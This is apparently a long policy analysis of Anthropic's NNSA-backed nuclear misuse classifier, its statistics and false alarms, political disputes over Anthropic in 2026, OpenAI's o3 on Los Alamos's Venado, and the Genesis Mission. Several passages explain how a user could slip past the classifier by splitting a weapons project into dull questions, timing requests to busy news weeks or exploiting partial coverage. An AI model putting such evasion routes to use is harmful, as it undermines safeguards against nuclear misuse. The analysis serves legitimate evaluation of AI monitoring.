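The classifier labelled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts "benign". Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported this figure as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected it. A false positive wastes a reviewer's time or annoys a student, while a miss may let somebody with bad intentions carry on unnoticed.

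Together the three figures imply how Anthropic made up the test set. Every wrong label was a missed harmful prompt. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, wrong labels made up 5.2% × *h* of the total, and this must equal the 3.8% of labels that were incorrect:

*h* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

The published figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, though rounding allows anything from about 71% to 75%. This mix is sensible for testing whether a classifier catches dangerous questions, but it differs greatly from the traffic of a public chatbot, where nearly all users are harmless.

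FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. If there were exactly 300, about 219 were harmful and 81 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. On these numbers, the detection rate is reasonably precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%.

The claim of no false positives is much weaker. A clean result on 81 benign prompts is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3.7%. A classifier with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81. The estimate uses the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the upper bound at about 3 ÷ *n* when there are no errors in *n* trials.

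A rate of 3.7% sounds small, but harmless users vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that one screened conversation in 1,000 is harmful. This is also an assumption, because Anthropic has said only that nuclear conversations are rare. Among 100,000 screened conversations, 100 would be harmful and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The number of false alarms would depend on the true false-positive rate:

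| True false-positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (the upper bound) | about 3,700 | about 2.5% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | about 49% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | about 90% |

The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign prompts in its test, but that is too few prompts to show how often its flags would be right in use. Nine in ten flags could be right, or, in the worst case, only one in 40.

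The worst case is probably far from the truth. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, and those are the hardest harmless prompts to classify. Requests for recipes or spreadsheet help are unlikely to be flagged, so the false-positive rate across ordinary traffic should be much lower. The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how common harmful conversations are. If one in 100 were harmful, about 21% of flags would be correct even at the upper bound of the false-positive rate.

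A larger test on harmless prompts would resolve most of this uncertainty. By the rule of three, 3,000 such prompts without an error would lower the upper bound on the false-positive rate to 0.1%, and 30,000 would lower it to 0.01%. Generating harmless nuclear questions takes little weapons expertise, though the NNSA's specialists might have to review the borderline ones.

The way Anthropic refined the classifier may also have inflated its final results. The company tested it, revised it after receiving the NNSA's comments, and tested it again. If the final figures came from prompts that had already guided those revisions, they overstate how well the classifier would perform on new ones. Anthropic did not say whether it kept a fresh set of prompts for the last round. It rightly called the testing preliminary, but the sample is too small to support the suggestion that the classifier "would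 not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions".

### False alarms on real conversations

Once deployed, the classifier soon produced false positives. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news during 2025, people asked Claude about the weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations as concerning. Anthropic concluded that the flagged conversations had nothing to do with misuse.

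A second tool, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, caught the mistake and correctly identified these exchanges as harmless. It reviews multiple flagged conversations together, which adds context that no single conversation provides. Questions about enrichment levels and bomb material may look odd coming from one user, but when many people ask them in a week when enrichment is on the front pages, they look like interest in the news.

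This second step changes the figures in the table considerably. In the worst case, with about 3,700 false alarms and 95 correct flags, if the summaries cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept every correct flag, about 185 false alarms would remain. Roughly a third of the flags that reached a human reviewer would then be right, compared with one in 40 before. The 95% is an invented figure, and Anthropic has not published the real one. The second step could also wrongly clear a real threat that resembles the news, and a person planning to misuse Claude might exploit this by waiting for a busy news week.

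Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier works outside the test came by accident. After deployment, it flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of the company's own red-teamers were giving Claude as part of routine work. The red-teamers did not know the classifier had been deployed, so they could not have adjusted their prompts to suit it. But a careful adversary would avoid alarming prompts, for example by splitting a project into dull engineering questions that never mention a weapon. Anthropic did not say how many prompts the red-teamers wrote, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate.

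Coverage also limits the classifier. In August 2025 it was an "experimental addition" that monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic, which Anthropic did not specify. If it screened one conversation in ten, it would have about a 9.5% chance of catching a single harmful one, even if it performed as well as it did in the laboratory. Someone who tried repeatedly would be more likely to be caught, unless they had found phrasing that the classifier reliably misses.

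### Khlaaf's objections

The best-known critic of the project is Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large AI companies. She set out her objections in October 2025 in Wired's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*.

Khlaaf doubts that the red teaming could have shown much. She argues that a language model depends on its training data, so if Claude never learned sensitive nuclear information, a year of failing to extract any proves very little. In her view, a classifier built on that inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be a poor safeguard. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which she had written earlier with two colleagues, similarly holds that the neural networks behind today's models cannot solve tasks outside their training data.

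In response, Anthropic told Wired that much of its safety work is building systems to identify and reduce risks that may come later, and gave the classifier as an example. This addresses the criticism that present models are harmless, since safeguards are worth building before they are needed, but not the criticism that the NNSA's testing was inconclusive. Anthropic could address that only by publishing results that are probably secret.

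Khlaaf's argument also assumes that the dangerous knowledge is secret. Livermore's Nth Country Experiment, which produced a bomb design from open sources, suggests otherwise. Much of what a weapons programme needs to know about enrichment, metallurgy and procurement is in textbooks, patents and court records, and a model may well have been trained on them. The classifier sorts conversations by what the user is trying to do, so it can be useful even if Claude's training data contained no secrets.

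Her second complaint is about reliability. Nuclear engineering requires precision, and she told Wired that language models can fail at quite basic mathematics. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* makes a related point about civil nuclear power. It cites Guerra and Khlaaf's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) and warns that even minute errors could breach safety limits. This is a strong reason to be careful about letting a model draft a reactor's safety case.

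This criticism is less convincing as an objection to the classifier. The classifier is unnecessary but harmless if models make too many mistakes to help a bomb designer, and it is needed if they become reliable enough to help. Models have also become much better at mathematics since 2025, which weakens the complaint and strengthens the case for watching how people use them. Khlaaf's criticism does apply directly to the classifier in that the classifier is itself a fallible AI system, and nobody outside Anthropic can check its false-positive rate.

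Khlaaf also asked whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to very sensitive national security data. According to the published account, Anthropic received less than that phrase suggests, because the NNSA did its testing in a secure environment and gave the company a list it had written for sharing. Her concern is stronger for future access, since a company that has helped solve one nuclear problem is well placed to ask for more data to solve the next. No public body outside the executive branch has reported on what the NNSA shared.

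The argument about priorities in *Mind the Gap* has held up better. Khlaaf and her colleagues argued that policymakers focused so heavily on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that they overlooked the military's existing use of commercial models for surveillance and targeting. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the government was about surveillance and autonomous weapons and had little to do with nuclear knowledge.

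### Whether other developers followed

Someone Anthropic catches can switch to another chatbot, so the classifier's value depends partly on whether other companies have something similar. Anthropic said that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and that it was making the resources available to other leading developers. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

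There is no public evidence that any of them did. Anthropic's account names no other user, and neither do the reports by Axios and FedScoop. Journalists describing the NNSA's work on nuclear classifiers in March 2026 still mentioned only Anthropic. Companies do not always announce their safeguards, so one of them may have quietly adopted the method or built its own. But Anthropic hoped for a "blueprint", and if others had followed it, that would be easy to advertise.

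The word "easily" may also have been optimistic, because a company copying the method would need the NNSA's agreement to use the list, people to build and run a classifier on its own traffic, and staff to review the flags.

The method hardly works for open-weight models. A developer can monitor conversations on its own servers but not on the computers of people who have downloaded its model, and those people could switch off any classifier shipped with it. The safeguard is therefore least likely to reach the people with the most to hide, provided that a somewhat weaker model is enough for them.

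### The order of February 2026

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nuclear weapons came up only in a thought experiment. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the argument came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a ballistic missile launched at the United States.

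On February 27, 2026, President Trump wrote on social media that every federal agency must "immediately cease all use of Anthropic's technology". The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon formally notified it on March 5. In federal law, the term refers to the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026) calls the move unprecedented and reports that a group of former defence and security officials protested to Congress, because the measure is meant to keep out foreign adversaries.

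Agencies were unsure exactly what the President had ordered. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that most agencies had to stop at once and that only the Pentagon had six months. But NASA said in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* that it too would meet a six-month deadline. Nearly three weeks later, various agencies had still received no formal guidance beyond the social media post, according to The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026).

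The agencies reacted very differently. The health department shut off Claude within hours, and an official told The Hill that staff lost chats and unfinished code. About 100 Treasury engineers had used Claude for programming, and a spokesman said they moved easily to other companies' products. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the whole government, ended the agreement that had offered Claude to agencies at almost no cost.

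The Department of Energy was slower, or at least quieter. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", and a department spokesperson told The Hill the same on March 17. The review presumably covered the classifier partnership, the laboratories' subscriptions and Anthropic's agreement under the Genesis Mission, but the department did not say what it included.

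### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued, and on August 27, six months after the President's order, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company against the wider federal restrictions. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the Pentagon's supply chain designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of defence contract work, while the California ruling remains in place. The Pentagon has told MeriTalk that it no longer uses Anthropic's products. Anthropic can still ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to review the D.C. decision.

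Because the NNSA is not part of the Pentagon, the California ruling is the one that affects its partnership with Anthropic. The ruling removes an obstacle but does not require the Department of Energy to work with the company. The laboratories are in a more awkward position because they also do projects for the Pentagon. A Livermore team could perhaps use Claude on work funded by the Department of Energy but not on a Pentagon contract. Some of the companies that help run the weapons laboratories are also defence contractors, which gives their lawyers a reason to be cautious. R&D World found that federally funded laboratories were unsure of the rules in the days after the order, and described compliance teams freezing new uses of Claude or keeping separate accounts for separate contracts.

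### What happened to the partnership and to Claude at the laboratories

The effect on the classifier partnership is undocumented. The NNSA has not announced the outcome of the review or publicly confirmed whether its staff kept red-teaming Claude after February 2026, and no one else has confirmed it either. The Hill wrote in March that the consequences for nuclear weapons research were unclear. By May, The Hill's *White House, Pentagon drift apart on Anthropic fight* (2026) reported that the White House was warming to the company while the Pentagon had not changed its position, so the politics around any decision may have changed more than once.

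The order's wording did not suit this kind of work. An agency that uses Claude to write code can switch to another model the same day, but the NNSA could not substitute another model in its testing because Claude was what it was testing. No one explained publicly whether testing counts as "use". NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, makes an exception for test and evaluation arrangements, which suggests that someone had noticed the problem.

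If the partnership did lapse, the classifier would have kept running, because it runs on Anthropic's computers and the company already has the list of indicators. The loss would come gradually, as new Claude models went without the NNSA's classified red teaming and the indicators still reflected what worried the agency's experts in 2025. Anthropic could update the classifier from open sources, but it would have no one with the right clearances to check the labels.

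More is known about the laboratories' use of Claude before the order than after it. When the President made his announcement, Claude was available across Livermore and at Lawrence Berkeley, a California laboratory that does open science, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The Department of Energy did not answer FedScoop's question about plans to phase Claude out. The department's published lists of AI uses are not much help, because federal inventories leave out national security uses and most research, which make up nearly everything of interest at a weapons laboratory. No public record shows that Livermore or Berkeley shut Claude off, or that use returned to normal after the August ruling.

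## Commercial AI models on the weapons laboratories' computers

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to let the three weapons laboratories run one of its models on a government supercomputer, and by August the model was working on a classified network. Weapons scientists can now ask it about secret work, which they cannot do with a model they reach over the internet. However, researchers doing unclassified science lost one of the best computers at Los Alamos. Nothing published suggests that nonproliferation researchers also lost computer time, but the laboratories disclose very little about who uses their machines.

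### OpenAI's model on Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement with OpenAI on January 30, 2025, covering the company's o-series models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI would put one of these models on Venado, then the laboratory's newest supercomputer, for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to share. Microsoft would help deploy it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). The companies and the laboratory did not announce a price.

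HPE built Venado in 2024 with Nvidia chips, 2,560 of which include a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs large AI models. Another 920 have only ordinary processors. In August 2025, Venado was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world.

In May 2025, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026. The briefcases held the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of o3, which had been available to the public since April. Staff used o3 from their desktop computers, much as anyone uses ChatGPT, but Venado, the supercomputer running it, has no connection to the internet.

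The exact date of Venado's move to the classified network is unclear. The laboratory described the move as under way at the start of May and as finished on August 28, when it announced that o3 was running (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Vox dates the move to August.

Before that, Venado had spent about a year on open science. Los Alamos National Laboratory's series *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) covers four of the projects, on material behaviour, material failure, DNA and disease, and power grids. In one of them, Danny Perez's group trained models that predict the forces between atoms, which helps in choosing materials for fusion reactor walls. Venado ran tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day for the group, so a new model was ready within 24 hours. Without Venado, the calculations for each model would have taken weeks. The scientists built these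 models themselves, so the results are not evidence of what o3 can do.

### Stated uses and missing results

Los Alamos wants to use Venado on the classified network to study how plutonium ages. The plutonium in US warheads is decades old, and its own radioactivity slowly damages it, so the laboratories have to judge how long it will last. Los Alamos also listed "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", without explaining what this involves. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI could help find explosives that are safer to handle and weapon components that are cheaper to make.

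The January announcements had promised much more, including new treatments for disease, better energy technology, protection for the power grid and earlier detection of biological and cyber threats. After Los Alamos reserved Venado for national security science, most of the health and energy research needed another computer.

Only OpenAI mentioned nonproliferation. It wrote in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that the partnership would support the laboratories' work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials worldwide. It also promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. Los Alamos did not list securing nuclear materials among Venado's uses in either of its announcements, and neither side described a nonproliferation project that would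 use the model.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hoped that AI would make scientists "10 times or 100 times more effective", according to OpenAI's account of an event with laboratory staff. No published result from o3 on Venado shows whether it has. In August 2025 Los Alamos reported that the national laboratories used OpenAI models for "hundreds of applications". It had used the same phrase in January, before the model reached Venado, so the figure does not measure use of Venado.

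Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the model was overwhelming from the start, but he gave no figures for users or questions. Heavy demand suggests that staff find the model convenient, but it is weak evidence that their science has improved.

### The classified cloud and Williams's argument

The NNSA has also begun to rent computing for secret work. It announced its Amazon cloud for secret and Restricted Data on June 30, 2026. The listed uses include product development, engineering, simulation and data analysis, and the agency expects the laboratories and production plants to share software there (NNSA, 2026).

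The agency calls this the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for such data, which appears to mean that one security approval covers the whole organisation. The agency already had a cloud for secret work. Nine months earlier, Sandia Lab News (2025) had reported that a team including Sandia staff had set up a Microsoft cloud, with Office 365, on the NNSA's national security network. That cloud was mainly for collaborating and sharing information, while Amazon's is also meant for heavier work, including simulation.

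Amazon says it gives laboratory staff "real-time access" to its chips and to frontier AI models, but neither Amazon nor the NNSA named a model that would run in the classified environment.

At an Amazon event on the day of the announcement, NNSA administrator Brandon Williams defended the use of commercial clouds. He said the agency had been the world's leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years because it needed to model thermonuclear explosions. Industry now invests far more in AI than the government does. According to FedScoop, he said the government "can no longer set the pace" and could not keep up when procurement takes five to seven years. He compared AI to a river, with industry in the fastest current and any agency that builds its own separate system drifting towards the bank.

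Williams is right about general-purpose AI models. No weapons laboratory has trained one to compete with OpenAI's. Grider told Vox that a supercomputer at Los Alamos now lasts three to five years, down from five or six, so one that took seven years to buy would be obsolete by the time it arrived.

His argument is less convincing for hardware. Los Alamos engineers worked with Nvidia and HPE on the processors for the laboratory's next computers, and pressed for fast access to memory, which weapons simulations need more than most commercial software does. The government also still sets the rules on secrecy. OpenAI had to deliver its model weights to Los Alamos because the laboratory could not send its secrets to OpenAI.

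### El Capitan, Mission and Vision

The NNSA still buys supercomputers as well as using the cloud. Its largest, El Capitan at Livermore, simulates nuclear warheads. In November 2024 it became the fastest machine on the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, at about 1.7 quintillion calculations a second. The Advanced Simulation and Computing programme paid for it from the Weapons Activities account. The government chose its builder in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, so the boom in commercial AI did not cause the purchase.

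Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced two more machines, Mission and Vision, that October. Mission will run only classified work and replace Crossroads, an older simulation computer. Vision will run the kind of unclassified research that Venado used to run. HPE (2025), which will build both, says they are part of a $370 million Department of Energy investment.

| Machine | Purpose | Who pays | Date |
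|---|---|---|---|
| Venado (Los Alamos) | Open science, then classified national security research | Unclear | Installed in 2024 |
| El Capitan (Livermore) | Classified weapons simulation | Weapons Activities | Dedicated in January 2025 |
| Tuolumne (Livermore) | Unclassified research on a smaller version of El Capitan | Weapons Activities, Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation and laboratory overhead | Running by late 2024 |
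| Mission (Los Alamos) | Classified weapons simulation and AI | Weapons Activities | First part due in late 2026 |
| Vision (Los Alamos) | Unclassified science and AI | Unclear | Due in 2027 or 2028 |
| Dirac (Oak Ridge) | Classified modelling of uranium enrichment | Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation | Requested for fiscal year 2027 |

The table leaves out the computers that the Genesis Mission is adding at Argonne and Oak Ridge for open science.

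Vision, the replacement for Venado, has been delayed. In August 2025 Los Alamos planned to install a new AI machine for basic research in 2026, but by October it expected Vision in 2027. Los Alamos is also getting a machine for classified work, Mission, and the laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 for the full deployment of both. Mission's first section, Starlight, should arrive before the end of 2026, ahead of Vision. Each graphics processor in the new machines should have over 12 times the AI performance of one in Venado. Los Alamos also plans a third system, Veritas, for research that the laboratory chooses.

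### How the laboratories share out machine time

The Advanced Simulation and Computing programme has traditionally divided time on its largest machines in rounds of about six months. Teams at the three weapons laboratories propose calculations, managers rank the proposals by how much the weapons programme needs them, and each successful project gets a share of the machine. Scheduling software enforces the shares. If a project is entitled to 20% of the time and has recently used only 5%, its next job moves up the queue. Other projects can use unclaimed hours.

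A simulation can wait hours to run, but chatbot users expect answers within seconds, so the laboratory has to keep some processors ready for the model at all times. If Los Alamos reserved, for example, 256 of Venado's 2,560 graphics processors (10%), simulations would lose about 2.2 million processor-hours a year, even if nobody used the model. Los Alamos has not published how many it actually reserves.

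Open-science users most clearly lost out when Venado moved to the classified network, which Vox reports cut off a number of research projects. Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computation at Los Alamos, said that the laboratory had always planned to move Venado but did so quickly because of "the incredible pace of innovation in AI". His account is believable, because *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) had already described plans for both public and classified research on the machine. Open-science users would eventually have lost access anyway, but AI hastened the move by an unknown amount of time, because Los Alamos has not said when it originally meant to move the machine.

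None of the four projects in the laboratory's series on Venado was about nonproliferation. A nonproliferation group could still have been among those that lost access, since some work in the field is unclassified and involves universities. A group with the right clearances may instead have gained access to o3 when it started running on the classified network. There is evidence that AI displaced open science on Venado, but none that it displaced nonproliferation work.

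The weapons programme pays for El Capitan and Mission and decides which work takes priority. Users from outside the programme, including those working on nonproliferation, can arrange to use the machines but have no guaranteed share. Nuclear Threat Science is in a similar position because the Department of Energy's budget request includes no dedicated supercomputer for it. If AI jobs take up more of the weapons programme's machines, users who depend on spare hours will be affected first. No published figures show whether this has happened.

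The Amazon cloud could help such users, because a team that rents computers doesn't have to queue behind weapon designers. But it has to pay by the hour, so its budget limits how much computer time it gets.

### Computers in the nonproliferation budget

Nonproliferation researchers have a firmer claim on Tuolumne because their account helped buy it. The account contributed $6 million in earlier years and pays $3 million a year from 2025 to 2027, for a total of $15 million. The Department of Energy plans no payments from it after that. The rest of the machine's funding comes from a research programme in the Weapons Activities account and from an overhead pool at Livermore. Laboratories fill such pools by charging their sponsors' projects, so nonproliferation programmes probably contribute a little that way too.

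The department's nonproliferation budget does not give Tuolumne's full price, but it can be roughly estimated from El Capitan's, which was about $600 million. Tuolumne has about a tenth as many processors. If it also cost a tenth as much, its price was $60 million, and a quarter of that came from the nonproliferation account. If computing time is divided in proportion to funding, nonproliferation work would get a quarter of Tuolumne's hours, which would be a valuable share to lose. There is no public sign that AI work has taken that time, but Livermore does not publish how the hours are divided.

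The $3 million is also less than 0.4% of the $819 million the department requests for nonproliferation research in 2027. Ending the payments would barely help an AI programme, but replacing the computer time would cost nonproliferation researchers far more than $3 million a year.

The Department of Energy wants $25 million in 2027 for Dirac, which would give analysts their own classified computer at Oak Ridge. It would support detailed models of how gas centrifuges enrich uranium, which analysts can use to estimate what a foreign enrichment plant could produce and how quickly. These models are physics simulations and don't depend on commercial AI.

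The machine may still reduce funding for other nonproliferation work. The request for the Nonproliferation Stewardship Program, which maintains the laboratories' expertise in enrichment and related fields, rises by only $12.4 million, which the department attributes to the computer upgrade. If the whole $25 million comes from that programme, the rest of it will have $12.6 million less than in 2026. The reduction would matter less if the department has finished other purchases by then, as it may have. Either way, the money would move from one kind of nonproliferation work to another, so AI would not be taking money from nonproliferation.

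### Testing for usefulness and testing for danger

Specialists can ask o3 secret questions when it runs on a classified computer, which solves one practical problem in evaluating a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Everyday use is not an evaluation, though, because an evaluation has to measure how much the model would add to what an outsider could already do. If a weapons physicist asks the model to speed up a simulation program and saves two days, she learns only that it is useful to her.

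The physicist's experience is still relevant, because a model that saves her two days might also save time for a trained engineer in a foreign weapons programme. But her experience becomes a safety finding only if somebody records it, compares it with other cases and passes what they can to the developer. Los Alamos and OpenAI have not described a procedure for doing this on Venado.

Their earlier work was closer to safety research. Before the Venado agreement, Los Alamos helped OpenAI assess whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, using "wet labs", where people handle real biological material. OpenAI expected the new partnership to lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That would add AI safety capacity, but so far the public evidence shows only that the model is in use.

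Any findings would also become outdated quickly. Los Alamos cannot use the internet to update a model on an isolated network, so each new version needs another delivery and installation. Vox named no model newer than o3 on Venado after the visit in January 2026. A study of o3 would reveal less about the models the public was using by then.

Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, told Vox that he and his colleagues don't discuss the probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe. In response, van der Weij worried on the LessWrong forum that some people at the laboratory do not seem concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. One manager's remark doesn't show how common this attitude is at the laboratory, and people can test a model well without holding a view on human extinction. But the remark suggests that the office sees AI mainly as a tool, which fits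 what it has said about Venado.

### Secrecy, errors and dependence on suppliers

Weapons laboratories share secrets only with cleared staff who need them for their work. A model that answers questions from many files could weaken this rule by combining facts that the laboratory had kept apart. Los Alamos protects its data by running its computers as a closed system, and Grider showed Keating a store of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data too sensitive for any accessible network. This isolation stops leaks to the outside, but preventing leaks between colleagues would require careful control over which files the model can read.

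Anthropic monitors conversations with Claude from its own servers, using a nuclear classifier. OpenAI cannot do the same on Venado because the computer is isolated, so it has to review uses in advance or rely on its cleared researchers and the laboratory's managers.

Errors are a more everyday danger. In OpenAI's tests, published in April 2025, o3 made false claims in about a third of its answers to questions about public figures, roughly twice the rate of the older o1. The results show that a model can reason better than its predecessor and still make up more facts, though the questions had little to do with nuclear weapons work.

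Los Alamos staff seemed relaxed about AI when they spoke to Vox. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses it to help run a particle accelerator, called it "just more math". Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, rejected the idea that the laboratory was building Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Neither remark addresses the more likely problem that a busy analyst will accept a plausible wrong answer.

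A better defence is the laboratories' habit of checking calculations against experiments, old test data and each other's work. These checks should catch a wrong number in a simulation, but they are less likely to catch a mistake in a summary of 200 old reports, because people ask for summaries to avoid reading the reports themselves.

Grider told Keating he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent" on the model. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division, said that for the first time on a really big scale, the laboratory was not in a leadership role. The February 2026 order against Anthropic showed that federal staff can lose a commercial model within hours. A copy on Venado can keep running if the supplier's service stops, but a political order or the terms of the contract could still end its use.

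The laboratories have more choice of chips than of models. Venado, Mission and Vision use Nvidia chips, while El Capitan and Tuolumne use AMD chips. Skills would be harder to replace. Junior scientists used to learn by doing routine research tasks that AI can now do faster. Earl Lawrence, the chief scientist of the National Security AI Office, told Keating that the laboratory needs to be "intentional" about how it trains the next generation.

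## The Genesis Mission and its funding

The Genesis Mission is the Department of Energy's programme for combining its laboratories' computers, data and AI models into one research platform. All 17 national laboratories take part, including the three that design weapons. One of the programme's 26 published challenges concerns nonproliferation, and none concerns making AI safer. Both chambers of Congress have rejected the large budget increase the White House requested, so the department has paid for Genesis mainly out of its existing research budgets.

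### FASST, the earlier plan

The Biden administration proposed a similar programme in 2024, called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Its four parts were preparing scientific data for AI, building larger AI computers, developing safe and trustworthy models, and applying them to science, energy and national security. In July 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act, which would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for FASST over five years.

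The bill also provided for a programme to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI, including the risk that models might help someone build a nuclear weapon. It would have put into law some of the testing that the White House ordered three months later in its national security memorandum, NSM-25. President Trump could rescind the memorandum on his own in June 2026, but he would have needed Congress to repeal a law.

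Neither chamber passed the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. If it had passed, appropriators would still have had to provide the money. FASST never got beyond the planning stage, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that broadly supports the newer programme.

### What the order set up

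President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, by signing Executive Order 14363. The order directs the Department of Energy to build the American Science and Security Platform, which will combine supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges for the platform and 270 days to demonstrate it on one of them. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, and the stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

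Slides that the Department of Energy presented to applicants in March 2026 explain who is building the platform. The Office of Science pays for two groups:

- The American Science Cloud connects the laboratories' computers and data and controls who may use them.
- The Transformational AI Models Consortium builds models and reusable software for the research teams.

The NNSA funds its own teams, which work alongside these groups. A materials scientist might use the finished platform to find a dataset in a shared catalogue, adapt a model to it and have an AI agent run simulations on a supercomputer in another state.

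The consortium's teams include "Safety and Security" and "Model Evaluation", which come closest to AI safety work in the public plans for the platform. They may do something else, since evaluating a scientific model often means checking whether it predicts an experiment correctly, and security may mean keeping hackers out. Another team is called "AI Self Improvement", a subject that worries many safety researchers. The slides don't describe what any of these three teams does. Safety appears in Genesis as the name of a team, whereas FASST made safe models one of its four main parts.

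Genesis also comes with new computers. Oak Ridge is getting Lux, built with AMD, and Argonne is getting Equinox and Solstice, built with Nvidia and Oracle. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Clare Zhang, 2026) reported that the laboratories expected to start Lux and Equinox in 2026. All three machines are at open-science laboratories, so they take no computing time away from nonproliferation users at Los Alamos or Livermore. They might also help researchers whose nonproliferation work is unclassified.

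### The companies that joined

In December 2025 the department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. These describe how the two sides hope to work together. The department also set up a Genesis Mission Consortium, whose members are expected to contribute computing power, technical expertise or AI tokens (the units companies use to measure how much their models are used). In return, members get access to the department's data, staff and facilities.

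By June 2026, the Department of Energy listed more than 60 partner organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but not Anthropic. President Trump's February 2026 order against the company is the obvious explanation, though the department has not confirmed it.

The value of the companies' contributions is hard to judge. Officials put it at more than $800 million in July 2026, and by November it had reached $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Much of this is computing and access to models, such as the $40 million in tokens and cloud credits that Google promised. These gifts can't be used to pay scientists' salaries, and a company can value them at its own list prices, though they cost it less than the same amount in cash.

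### Sorting the 26 challenges

The department published its challenges in the second week of February 2026, according to AIP's *The Week of Feb 16, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. Each gets about a page in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. The table places each one under its main stated goal:

| Main goal | Number | Subjects |
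|---|---|---|
| Energy and industry | 12 | Manufacturing, buildings, biotechnology, critical minerals, nuclear power, fusion, nuclear cleanup, microelectronics, data centres, water, the power grid, underground energy |
| Discovery science | 6 | Quantum algorithms, quantum systems, autonomous laboratories, new materials, particle accelerators, fundamental physics |
| Weapons design and production | 5 | Weapon materials, old nuclear data, experiments, links between design and production, safety paperwork |
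| Nuclear counterterrorism and emergency response | 2 | Responding to nuclear threats, tracing nuclear material |
| Nonproliferation | 1 | Detecting proliferation |
| Safety or evaluation of AI | 0 | None |

Some of these choices are debatable. Biotechnology could count as discovery science. Tracing nuclear material helps catch smugglers as well as terrorists, so a reader could reasonably count two nonproliferation challenges.

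The count of zero for AI safety includes only challenges that set out to find or reduce the dangers of AI systems, for example by testing models that other people use. It excludes promises to test a project's own tool, which any careful engineer would do anyway. Including such promises would raise the count to three, because the challenges on proliferation and on nuclear threats both include plans to red-team their own systems, and the one on safety paperwork includes plans for a method for testing what its AI writes. These methods would add to AI safety capacity if the NNSA shared them with other AI developers, but the department does not mention any plan to do so.

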